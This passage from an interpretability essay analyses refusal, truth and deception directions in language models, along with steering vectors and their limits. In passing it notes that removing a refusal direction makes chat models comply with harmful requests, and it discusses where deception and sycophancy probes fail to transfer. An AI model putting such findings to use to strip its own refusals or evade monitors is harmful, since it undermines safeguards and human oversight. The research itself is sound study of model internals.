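To balance the prompts, a researcher could independently vary the properties that usually occur together. Each role could have formal and informal versions, each version could be factual or fanciful, and the character could identify as an AI in half the cases. The difference in means for tone, factuality or self-description would then no longer include the effects of the other two. If the old axis combines all three properties, it should have a substantial cosine with each of these differences. Similar roles, such as evaluator, examiner and reviewer,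 also give one kind of character three rows in the data. Grouping them and giving each group equal weight prevents the number of similar roles from determining which component comes first.

The wording of responses is harder to balance, since a pirate and an accountant usually phrase things differently. One solution is to write a single set of responses and have the model read them after each role's system prompt. Any difference between the average activations over the response tokens must then come from the role. If an axis disappears under this test, it probably reflected the style of the text.

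A researcher can also reverse a random half of the scales that have two poles. This changes the components only if the analysis centres the vectors, as is also true of the paired differences of Zou and colleagues.

To test whether different kinds of role produce the same axis, a researcher could run PCA separately on human professions and fantastical beings, then compare the first components. If one variable lies behind the axis, both groups should give similar directions. If the axis is an aggregate, the professions might vary mainly in formality and the fantastical beings in how they describe themselves. The professions all resemble the Assistant, so they may vary little along a shared direction, which could then appear as their second or third component. The comparison should therefore include the variance along the original axis in each group as well as the order of the components. Splitting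 the questions in half and computing a vector for each role from each half gives a measure of noise, since the two vectors should differ only by sampling error.

Mahadik and Skapars could apply the same method to the two sycophancy clusters by building a separate set of personas for each cluster and checking whether both sets give the same first component.

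## Refusal and truth as tests of whether one direction covers every case

Researchers have compared directions across different kinds of case most thoroughly for refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction mediates refusal. They computed it by subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones. Removing this direction made chat models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But chat models also decline requests that are impossible, incomplete or outside their competence. If one variable caused every refusal, a direction computed from one kind of refusal should work equally well for the others.

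The same question arises for truth, since a direction that separates true from false statements about cities may or may not separate honest from dishonest answers. Three structures are plausible for both refusal and truth, and they lead to different predictions.

| Structure | Directions for different kinds of case | A probe trained on one kind | Removing one kind's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | nearly identical | works on every kind | affects every kind |
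| Common core with specific parts | moderately similar | works partly on other kinds | affects its own kind most |
| Several variables meeting at one output | different early on, similar near the output | works on other kinds only near the output | affects only its own kind early on, every kind near the output |

A fire alarm has the third structure if a smoke detector and a wall handle ring the same bell through separate wires. Someone who measured only the current at the bell would find a single variable.

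### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a refusal direction for each of 11 categories of prompt. Six categories concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice. Four contain requests a model cannot fulfil, such as transcribing a recording, recalling its childhood, or answering a question with missing details. The last comes from a test of over-refusal, in which harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones. Each direction is the difference between the mean activations on 32 prompts the model should decline and on 32 harmless ones.

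In Gemma-2-9B, the 11 directions typically have cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and all 55 cosines average 0.55. Sampling error can't explain why the directions differ, because fresh samples from a single category gave directions with average cosines above 0.95. By the earlier formula for the average correlation, the leading direction among these 11 vectors accounts for at least 59 percent of their summed squares. A researcher who pooled the categories would therefore find a dominant "refusal" component.

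Tetrads show that this component leaves out part of the structure. If each category's direction combined one shared direction with a part unrelated to the other categories, the cosines would behave like correlations in Spearman's model, and the three tetrad products would be equal for any four categories.

| | Incomplete requests | Hate speech | Help with crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as human | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
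| Incomplete requests | | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Hate speech | | | 0.92 |

The products are 0.42, 0.17 and 0.17. Hate speech and help with crimes must share something that the other two categories lack. The same grouping appears across the whole set. The average cosine is 0.71 among the seven safety-related categories, 0.64 among the other four, and 0.42 between the two groups. This looks like a bifactor model, with a general refusal direction and another direction for each group.

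The general part may be partly an artefact, however. Ten of the 11 directions subtract an average taken from the same pool of harmless prompts. Let m₁ and m₂ be the averages for two categories and b the average for the harmless prompts, and suppose that the three vectors have length one and are at right angles. Then

(m₁ − b) · (m₂ − b) = b · b = 1

and each difference has length √2, so the cosine between the differences is 1/2. Two completely unrelated categories could thus produce a cosine in the middle of the typical range. The shared pool can't easily explain the grouping, though, since it enters almost every pair in the same way. Nor does it always produce a high cosine. The direction for general safety prompts uses the shared pool, yet its cosines with the four non-safety directions are only 0.13 to 0.31. For the over-refusal direction, which has its own harmless prompts, they are −0.06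 to 0.24.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. It uses 213 matched sets of four prompts, each with one refused prompt of each kind and a control for each. At every layer, the two refused prompts were less similar to each other than the two controls were, so a shared prompt template can't explain whatever the two refusals have in common.

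*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) finds that the directions for harmful requests and for refusals in which the model refers to itself are 75 degrees apart in Gemma-2-9B, a cosine of 0.26. Both directions use the same ordinary prompts as a baseline, which would tend to make them more similar. Removing either direction mainly reduced the corresponding kind of refusal, which could not happen if a single variable controlled both kinds.

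### Similar refusal rates, different refusals

Joad and colleagues also steered along each of the 11 directions, using 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 harmless ones. At the main strength, Gemma refused at least 92 percent of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93 percent of the harmless ones with every direction. They conclude that the directions act as one control knob, with nearly the same trade-off between proper and excessive refusals.

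Rates this close to 100 percent can hide differences between directions. At a lower strength, every direction produced refusals for at least 94 percent of the prompts that called for one, but refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 47 percent with the direction for incomplete requests to 100 percent with the direction for help with crimes. The curves of refusal rate against strength have a similar shape, but the safety directions reach the maximum at lower strengths.

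The directions also changed the reasons given for refusing. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for prompts that treat the model as human, all 25 sampled refusals of harmful requests cited its limits as an AI. With the direction for general safety prompts, all 25 cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where safety was the most common reason (48 percent) even with the first direction.

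Subject matter could in principle explain such differences, but each category covers many subjects. Joad and colleagues also rewrote the prompts used to derive some directions, keeping the topic but changing the kind of refusal the prompts were likely to produce. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals citing those limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites had little or no effect, so the control only partly supports their interpretation.

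Removing a direction gives different results from adding one. Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety prompts and retested 47 prompts per category that Gemma had originally refused. Gemma still refused 34 to 45 percent in the four non-safety categories, compared with 0 to 15 percent in the safety categories. The other two models also still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent in the non-safety categories, except for incomplete requests, where they refused 11 and 15 percent. The exception among the safety categories was one in which Llama still refused 43 percent of prompts.

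More than half of Gemma's non-safety refusals therefore depended on the safety direction, but not all. The exact split deserves little weight, because the effect of removing a direction evidently depends a lot on which prompts define it. In another test on Gemma, removing the direction for any single category reversed at most 14 percent of refusals, and removing the general safety category's own direction reversed only 2 percent.

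### A shared core of features

To explain why different directions have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used SAEs. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of their top 1,000 features, out of 16,384 in the SAE. Two random lists would share about 61.

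They describe this as a shared core of refusal features plus many specialised ones, for example for harassment or for transcribing audio. The 11 directions would then be different mixtures of largely the same features. To support this, they averaged the directions of each category's top ten features and steered with the result. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts again rose together, whereas random features had much weaker effects.

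The overlap figures probably overstate the size of the shared core. Few SAE features are active at any one token, so a list of 1,000 may include many that were hardly ever active on these prompts. If the ranking puts these tied features in the same order for every category, they count as shared. Using the same harmless prompts for every category also makes the rankings more similar. The feature labels are uncertain too, because the language model that wrote them described one feature as detecting requests for malware when given prompts about crime, and requests to transcribe attached media when given prompts about unsupported tasks.

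### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They looked for perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_N such that every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

also controls refusal. These combinations form a cone, and in two dimensions the cone is a quarter of a plane. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, possibly because their activations have more entries.

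Directions in a cone like this can have moderately high cosines without sharing a common core. Even when the five basis directions of a cone are orthogonal, two directions picked at random from it have an average cosine of 0.70, almost exactly the average among the seven safety-related categories of Joad and colleagues. The random directions overlap because their weights on the basis directions are never negative, just as the two unrelated abilities never lower a test score.

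Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other because later layers combine them. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual difference-in-means direction, but removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions satisfy it if removing one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other unchanged at every layer.

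Optimising for this criterion still produced several refusal directions. Each had a weaker effect than the one before, but removing more of them together had a larger effect. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. They also showed that wording alone can change how strongly one of these directions appears in the activations, so activations can vary along it without artificial intervention.

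They acknowledge one weakness, which is that they trained every direction towards the same target responses. Several directions could also feed into one later variable, so they would be independent where the researcher intervenes but not afterwards. *Refusal Register* avoids the first problem because it starts from different kinds of prompt and finds different effects on them.

The number of dimensions seems to depend on what counts as refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one dimension is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, although several distinct directions work about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, even five dimensions did not reliably capture all the variation that steering can produce. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes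 two directions that turn wrong answers into refusals equally well, but only one of them moves the activations towards the pattern of the model's ordinary refusals.

### Judging harm and declining to answer

A model can encode a request as harmful and still answer it, or refuse a request it does not encode as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such mismatches to find out what the activations represent. They looked at the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which has a few formatting markers after the instruction.

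At the end of the instruction, harmful prompts that the model later answered lay closer to other harmful prompts, and harmless prompts that it later refused lay closer to other harmless ones. At the end of the whole prompt, prompts grouped by the model's response instead, so harmful prompts that it answered lay with harmless ones that it answered. This suggests that a judgment of harm forms before a decision to refuse.

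Zhao and colleagues used the difference in means at two tokens to find a harmfulness direction at one and a refusal direction at the other. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions is only about 0.1. This doesn't by itself show that harmfulness and refusal are separate variables, since one variable could point in different directions at two tokens. Their interventions are stronger evidence. They asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

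A reader of the online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that this test counts "No" as a refusal, although answering "No" is not declining to answer. The refusal direction might simply favour negative words, and the results for harmful requests suggest that it does. Adding the direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No", so the model denied that a dangerous request could cause harm. A direction that represented judged harmfulness would favour "Certainly" instead. The objection therefore supports the claim that harmfulness and refusal are separate, but it also suggests that "refusal direction" may be the wrong name. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may mostly encourage the words that models use to refuse, and left open whether models have a concept of declining.

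Harmfulness also seems to have several directions. Zhao and colleagues report that it varies more between risk categories than refusal does. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* tracks subcategories of harm through the training of Olmo 3 7B and finds that they share a structured region but do not converge on one direction.

Refusal also transfers between many languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found roughly parallel directions across 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. However, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found a direction parallel to the English one for only one of four less-resourced languages.

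For refusal, I think this evidence best fits several variables feeding one output. Different judgments, such as "this is harmful" or "I lack the information", would lead to a shared stage that produces the words of a refusal. Joad and colleagues took their SAE features from the token just before the response, where such a stage should be most visible, and they note that earlier tokens might look different. Their common core could therefore be the output stage, with the category-specific features left over from the judgments that feed it. The selective effects of removal are evidence against one variable behind every refusal, but they are compatible with either of the other two structures. The change between the two tokens favours several variables feeding one output.

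### One truth direction or two

Early research on truth followed a similar course. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that true and false statements separate along one direction, across several topics and sentence structures. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that some probes fail when a statement contains "not". Bürger and colleagues explained the failure in 2024 with two directions. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In a simplified version of their account, the centred activation is

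h = t g + t p q

where g is a general truth direction and q is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. On affirmative statements, h = t(g + q), so a probe trained on them learns g + q. On negated statements, h = t(g − q). If g and q are at right angles, the probe's output there is

t(|g|² − |q|²)

The probe works if g is longer than q, fails if they are equally long, and gets every answer backwards if q is longer.

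For statements about where cities are, q has a simple interpretation because the product tp equals 1 exactly when the city is in the country named. "Paris is in France" (true, affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false, negated) both have tp = 1. A network could therefore first represent that Paris is in France and only later combine that with the word "not".

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found a sequence of this kind. They trained probes at every layer of four models and measured them by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always scores the false statement higher. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, q explained about 38 percent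 of the truth-related variance and g about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 percent, and in the middle layers g explained more than q.

The two-dimensional account therefore describes one stage of processing. A researcher who tested only layer 7 would reject a general truth direction, and one who tested only later layers might miss q.

### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

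The general direction that emerges later still has limits. Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks, ranging from ones that need a single fact to ones that need several steps. Probes trained on single facts worked on negated statements and on pairs of facts, but not on claims such as "exactly two of these five cities are in Germany". A probe trained on a two-city version of that task reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city version. A probe trained on the five-city version itself reached 0.82, so truth was partly readable there, but along a different direction.

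Arithmetic showed a similar decline. Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. This is weaker evidence for separate truth directions, because the model may not have computed the harder answers. Harder statements were also longer, which could have affected the probes.

Poulis and colleagues compared the truth direction for bare statements with the one for statements that followed a question such as "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles. Adding the question also made the truth directions for arithmetic and facts more alike. Probes trained on two-operation equations transferred only weakly to simple facts when the statements were bare, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the question came first.

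One possible reason is that the probed token then comes just before the model's reply. Different calculations may lead to the same "yes" or "no" at that point, much as different reasons may lead to the same refusal. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' replies, so they can't confirm this. Comparing prompts in which "yes" means true with prompts in which "yes" means false would separate a statement's truth from the planned answer.

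### Transfer to deception

A common test of whether a probe has found a general variable is whether it transfers to a new kind of case, but the test is weak if the old and new cases share another feature the probe could use. *Rift* (2026) trained probes to tell honest answers from lies about geography, science or history in a small Qwen model, with 12 facts per subject. Every probe worked perfectly on the other two subjects. But the lies followed the same template in all three, so the probes may have detected the template rather than dishonesty. The paper suggests training on one format of deception and testing on another.

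Testing on held-out kinds of case is more demanding, though it can't remove every confound. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, trained probes to separate coherent statements from contradictions and paradoxes, and always tested them on cases absent from training. The probes reached 79 percent balanced accuracy, against 50 percent for chance. But all the coherent statements served as controls, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Lee declines to infer a single concept of impossibility from the result.

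Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test of truth directions so far in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They wrote or adapted five types of statement, which are true or false by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or ethically, where a true statement describes acceptable behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

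They then tested two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who believed a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model changed its answer to match the user's. In the other data set, they prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violated the instruction and counted as the lie.

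Probes trained on the five ordinary types of truth reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both the reversed and the sycophancy data sets. On the reversed data set, a probe that tracked only literal truth should have scored near 0, and one that tracked whether the model was doing what the user expected should have scored near 1, so the probes tracked neither consistently. The sycophancy result is harder to interpret, because a model that defers to an expert may have changed its estimate of the right answer, in which case there would be no lie to detect.

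Post-training seems to widen the gap. Probes trained on the four ordinary types other than ethics scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version.

### What a joint probe can show

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the data sets together, and it worked well on all of them. They argue that a general direction therefore exists, and that probes transfer poorly from one data set to another because training on a single data set fails to find it. They think directions of every degree of generality coexist.

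A joint probe can work even if the domains share no truth variable. If each of k domains has its own truth direction at right angles to the others, and truth in a domain changes activations only along that domain's direction, then the sum of the k directions separates true from false in every domain. Scaled to length one, the sum keeps 1/√k of the separation that a domain's own direction gives, or 38 percent for seven domains. That can be enough if the true and false groups are far apart. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may be such sums.

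Their other results are also evidence against a single truth variable. They repeatedly found a general direction, removed it and searched again, which produced five perpendicular directions that each worked across the domains. After removing general directions, they could still find others that were accurate in one domain and close to chance elsewhere. They also erased one type of truth at a time and estimated how the rest was shared. Most of it was shared by groups of three to six domains, with less that was common to all or unique to one.

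Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosines are a poor guide to transfer. They compared two probes w_A and w_B using the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data predicted transfer almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The two measures can differ widely because the data varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, and differences between probes in the remaining dimensions barely affect any score. The high R² is not very surprising, since a probe whose scores closely follow those of a successful probe should also succeed. But the result means that cosines between refusal directions also need to be checked against the correlation between scores before anyone uses them to judge how much the categories share a mechanism.

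Steering did not support the general direction. On 1,024 factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B, steering along domain-specific directions raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5 percent on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7 percent. Both effects are small, and factual questions favour directions derived from factual data.

For ordinary statements in the middle and later layers, the evidence supports a common core for truth with additional domain-specific parts, though the core covers some groups of domains better than others. It doesn't extend to sycophantic answers or role-played dishonesty, so a monitor for these would need training examples of them. When the model has to judge a statement, part of the apparent core may represent the answer it is about to give.

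## What steering and removing a direction can show

Arditi and colleagues found a direction that was sufficient for refusal, because adding it made the model refuse, and necessary, because removing it stopped the refusals, at least on the prompts tested. Researchers tend to trust these tests of sufficiency and necessity most, but a direction can pass both even when several unrelated variables produce the behaviour.

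### Four variables and one output

Suppose a layer represents four independent variables, x₁ to x₄, each with variance one, along perpendicular directions. A later layer adds them to get y, which sets how strongly the model flatters the user.

| Intervention | Length of the added vector | Effect on y |
|---|---|---|
| Raise x₁ by 2 | 2 | rises by 2 |
| Raise x₃ by 2 | 2 | rises by 2 |
| Raise all four by 0.5 | 1 | rises by 2 |
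| Remove the direction of x₁ | – | variance falls from 4 to 3 |
| Remove the direction of the sum | – | variance falls from 4 to 0 |

Steering along any one variable can have the same effect on y as steering along the sum, though the sum needs a vector only half as long. Each variable is sufficient for flattery, but none is necessary. The sum is both sufficient and necessary, but only because y is the sum. Any output that depends linearly on a layer has a direction that is both, however many variables contribute to it.

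With only one output, the sum trivially counts as a unitary mechanism, since every cause affects y through it. Now let y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄, and add a second output, z = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₄, which sets how readily the model hides its mistakes. Steering along the sum raises y and z equally, and removing the sum eliminates 90 percent of the variance of each. But the causes don't affect both outputs through a single variable, because raising x₁ raises y twice as much as z, and raising x₃ does the reverse. A researcher would discover this only by changing the causes one at a time.

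Removing a direction can also miss a real cause. If x₁ and x₂ can each trigger a behaviour alone, removing either one leaves the behaviour intact. Removal can also abolish a behaviour by breaking the model, as zeroing the massive activations did in LLaMA2-7B. Replacing those activations with their averages did no harm, so researchers who remove a direction should try the average as well as zero, and test the model on unrelated tasks.

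Steering can fail even when the layer contains the concept. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, read answers from a model's intermediate layers either by applying the model's output matrix directly to a layer's activations or by first passing the activations through a small trained network. On sequences such as the days of the week, the trained network recovered the next item 91 percent of the time at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, but the direct readout recovered nothing before layer 18. Steering with a difference in means did nothing at layer 13 and worked at layer 24. Across 24 pairs of answer classes, the direct readout's best accuracy predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. All of these tasks had one-word answers, which favours a measure based on the next token. Still, a failed steering test may mean only that the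 direction does not yet align with the output at that layer.

### The null-space argument

In the example with one output, raising x₁ by 1 and lowering x₂ by 1 leaves y unchanged, so a researcher can add any multiple of this change to a steering vector without affecting flattery. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue more generally that behaviour cannot identify a unique steering vector.

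Let o(h) be the model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token, when a layer's activation is h. For small steering strengths α,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J, the Jacobian, lists how fast each logit changes with each entry of the activation. Suppose some non-zero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0. Such vectors make up the null space of J. Then for any number β,

J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv

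so v and v + βv₀ produce the same logits. If v has any effect at all, it can't be parallel to v₀, so every choice of β gives a different direction. There are therefore infinitely many steering vectors with the same effect.

The algebra is correct, but the proof requires a nonzero v₀ in the null space of J. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary, typically tens of thousands, and only a few thousand columns, so its null space may contain only zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that large networks respond only weakly to most directions, which would make the equivalence only approximate. J also changes from prompt to prompt. Their definition of equivalence covers all prompts, so v₀ would have to lie in the null space of J for every prompt, and the proof does not show that such a vector exists.

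A weaker version avoids both problems. Researchers usually score a behaviour with one number per prompt, such as how formal the answer is. In the linear approximation, each prompt then imposes one constraint on v₀, so a test with 100 prompts leaves at least 3,996 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B free. A behavioural test of ordinary size therefore can't identify a direction without another assumption.

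One such assumption is that we should prefer the shortest vector with a given effect, which is always unique. In the four-variable example, the shortest vector that raises y by 2 raises every variable by 0.5. The shortest vector lies along the direction that determines the output, so it gives the aggregate direction whenever several variables feed the output.

### Whether the steering did anything

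Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the argument by steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the middle layer. They computed a difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts for each of five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They steered with this vector, with and without a random vector at right angles added to it, and used classifiers to score the trait in the model's answers to 100 new prompts. They measured the gap between the two sets of answers by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated gaps below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, the gap averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. With 50 random vectors, the averages for single traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.29.

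These gaps compare two steered models with each other, so they would also be small if neither vector had much effect. Suppose the average formality score is 0.50 without steering, 0.52 with the steering vector and 0.50 with the altered vector, and the standard deviation is 0.20. The gap between the two vectors is then 0.1 standard deviations, which counts as equivalence, but the gap between the steering vector and no steering is the same size. The gaps could also be small because the added vectors had length one. If the steering vector had length 10, adding one of them would turn it by less than 6 degrees.

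In another experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the difference in means for each trait with the PC1 of the same activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the gaps in behaviour never exceeded about 0.25. The simplest explanation is that the vectors had little effect on the classifiers' scores, although Venkatesh and Kurapath take the result as striking evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent. The sign of PC1 is arbitrary, and if PC1 strongly affected a trait, reversing it should have the opposite effect. Unless someone had fixed the signs, about half of the ten comparisons should therefore have shown large gaps, but none did.

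The paper's appendix does include an unsteered baseline for logits. It reports how far the steering vector moved the logits, and how much further they moved when the researchers added a perpendicular vector of the same length. The table divides the second distance by the first. If the added vectors lay in the null space, every entry would be close to zero.

| Trait | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | 54% | 94% |
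| Sentiment | 71% | 93% |
| Truthfulness | 59% | 105% |
| Politeness | 84% | 100% |
| Agreeableness | 71% | 85% |

In Qwen, a random perpendicular vector changed the logits about as much as steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise instead that adding the perpendicular vector had only 47 to 73 percent of the effect of replacing the steering vector with a random one. The average for Qwen was 71 percent, which is what we would expect if the model were equally sensitive to all directions. Replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular one, so the expected ratio is 1/√2, or 71 percent.

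Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the size of the null space has a similar problem. They ran 200 prompts and counted the dimensions along which activations varied appreciably, finding about 60 of 4,096 in Llama. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95 percent would have looked unused in any model of this width. Later layers may also respond strongly to a direction even if activations rarely vary along it on ordinary prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check their estimate against the Jacobian.

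*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis by Joschka Braun, provides better evidence that steering vectors are not unique. It derived steering vectors for 36 behaviours from seven styles of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet each style moved answers in the intended direction on average, compared with no steering, and by similar amounts. But for some pairs of styles, the examples that one vector steered well tended to be those that the other steered badly. Vectors with similar average effects can therefore still act differently, as did the refusal directions that produced similar refusal rates but different reasons.

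A fair comparison should report how each vector changes each example relative to no steering, at several strengths. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) also excludes cases where the unsteered model already expressed the target concept, so that they don't count as successes. It found that success rises with steering strength, then falls when steering is too strong. Two vectors could therefore look equivalent at a strength where both are too weak or where both ruin the text.

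### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors for writing code

Some perpendicular vectors do have large and similar effects. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a 2024 blog post, started from a vector of length 7 that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer ordinary questions with Python code when added at layer 8. The author then optimised new vectors to produce the same average activation at layer 16, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The model's activations have 2,048 entries, so at most 2,048 such vectors can exist. Nearly 900 of them made the model write code, mostly in Python. Later vectors worked less well, and most after about the 1,030th did not produce code.

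So many perpendicular vectors do not seem able to all work by pointing towards one "coding" direction c, because the squared cosines between c and any set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. At most 11 of them can have a cosine of 0.3 with c. If 800 have equal cosines, each cosine is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035, so each vector is about 88 degrees or more from c.

A long vector can have a sizeable component along c even if its cosine with c is small. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.7, the same as a vector of length 7 with a cosine of 0.1. The new vectors were about 20 long, and when the author shortened some of them to 7, steering with them no longer produced code. One coding direction could therefore explain all the results so far.

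Steering with the average of the first 20 vectors produced no code, and the average of the first two produced code only some of the time. A shared component along c can't explain this, because if each of the 20 vectors has a component of 0.7 along c, so does their average, which should then produce code just as well. The null-space argument can't explain it either, because if Jv₁ and Jv₂ are equal, steering with the average of v₁ and v₂ must have the same effect as steering with either. The model's response to these vectors is far from linear.

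The post discusses two explanations and presents neither as satisfactory. One is that the model stores many copies of its representation of a common concept such as coding, so that in each context it can use the copy that interferes least with other features. According to the post, this probably wouldn't require 800 copies. If the copies' effects simply added up, the average should also have worked, so each copy would need a threshold above a twentieth of its usual strength.

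The other explanation is that the vectors are adversarial: optimisation found unnatural inputs that happen to push later layers into the right state. Their unusual length and the failure of averaging both fit this. But the vectors also worked on prompts other than the one used to find them, which adversarial vectors would not necessarily do. The author suggests letting the model write code without steering and checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its activations. If none are, the vectors show what layers 9 to 16 can be made to do, but little about how the model normally decides to write code.

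The 800 vectors aren't evidence against a single coding variable at layer 16. The optimisation required all of them to produce the same state there, so they could be many ways to set one variable. We can't infer the number of mechanisms any better from many sufficient directions than from one.

### Agreement among the differences

Steering often fails on individual examples even when it works on average. In Braun's thesis, steering moved about a third of all test examples away from the intended answer, with the proportion ranging from 3 to 50 percent across behaviours. The best indication of which behaviours would respond was the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference in activations within each training pair. The steering vector is the average of these differences. Where the similarities were high, steering had larger effects and moved fewer examples the wrong way.

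Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 data sets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They defined steerability as how fast the model's preference for the target answer rises with steering strength. The average cosine correlated with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. A signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the variance within the two groups of activations, correlated about as strongly, at 0.69 to 0.82. Both correlations remained strong when they controlled for layer or data set.

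To find out why agreement matters, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known target feature and randomly selected other features as noise. The average cosine had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how closely the steering vector matched the true feature. It was only weakly related to how many noise features were active (−0.33) and unrelated to how much the feature directions overlapped. Agreement among the pairs therefore seems to measure how well averaging has cancelled out accidental differences between them. Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that their results for real models are correlations, and that a third factor could cause both agreement and steerability. They tested only multiple-choice questions.

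High agreement does not by itself show that there is one mechanism, because the artificial data had one true feature by design. If every training pair instead changed all four variables in the earlier example by the same amount, every difference would point along their sum and the average cosine would be 1, even though the four variables are independent. Agreement shows that the pairs are alike, which depends on how the researcher wrote them.

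Low agreement is more informative if researchers also compare the pairs' differences with each other. Suppose half the pairs change only x₁ and the other half change only x₂, by equal amounts. Each difference then has a cosine of 0.71 with the steering vector. The average cosine would be the same if every pair changed one shared variable and also had an equally large accidental difference of its own. But the cosine between two differences is either 0 or 1 in the first case and always about 0.5 in the second, so a plot of these pairwise cosines would reveal the two groups.

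### Brain lesions as removal experiments on g

A focal brain lesion, which is damage confined to one area, is something like the removal of a direction. It disables part of the system, and psychologists can then test a range of abilities to see which suffer. Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, use this evidence to choose between models that fit test scores equally well. They argue that focal damage to the cortex impairs some abilities and not others, so the right model must allow one ability to fall without the rest.

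| Model | Protzko and Colom's verdict | How a defender could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | excluded | Abilities help each other grow in childhood, and an injury in adulthood does not rerun that growth. |
| Process sampling | excluded | Damage to processes that only one domain uses is local. Only damage to executive processes must be general. |
| Correlated abilities without g | excluded | Abilities can correlate because of shared genes or schooling without depending on each other. |
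| Bonds | one form possibly survives | The bonds that similar tests use may lie close together in the brain. |
| Hierarchical or bifactor model with g | survives | An injury can damage a narrower ability and spare g. |

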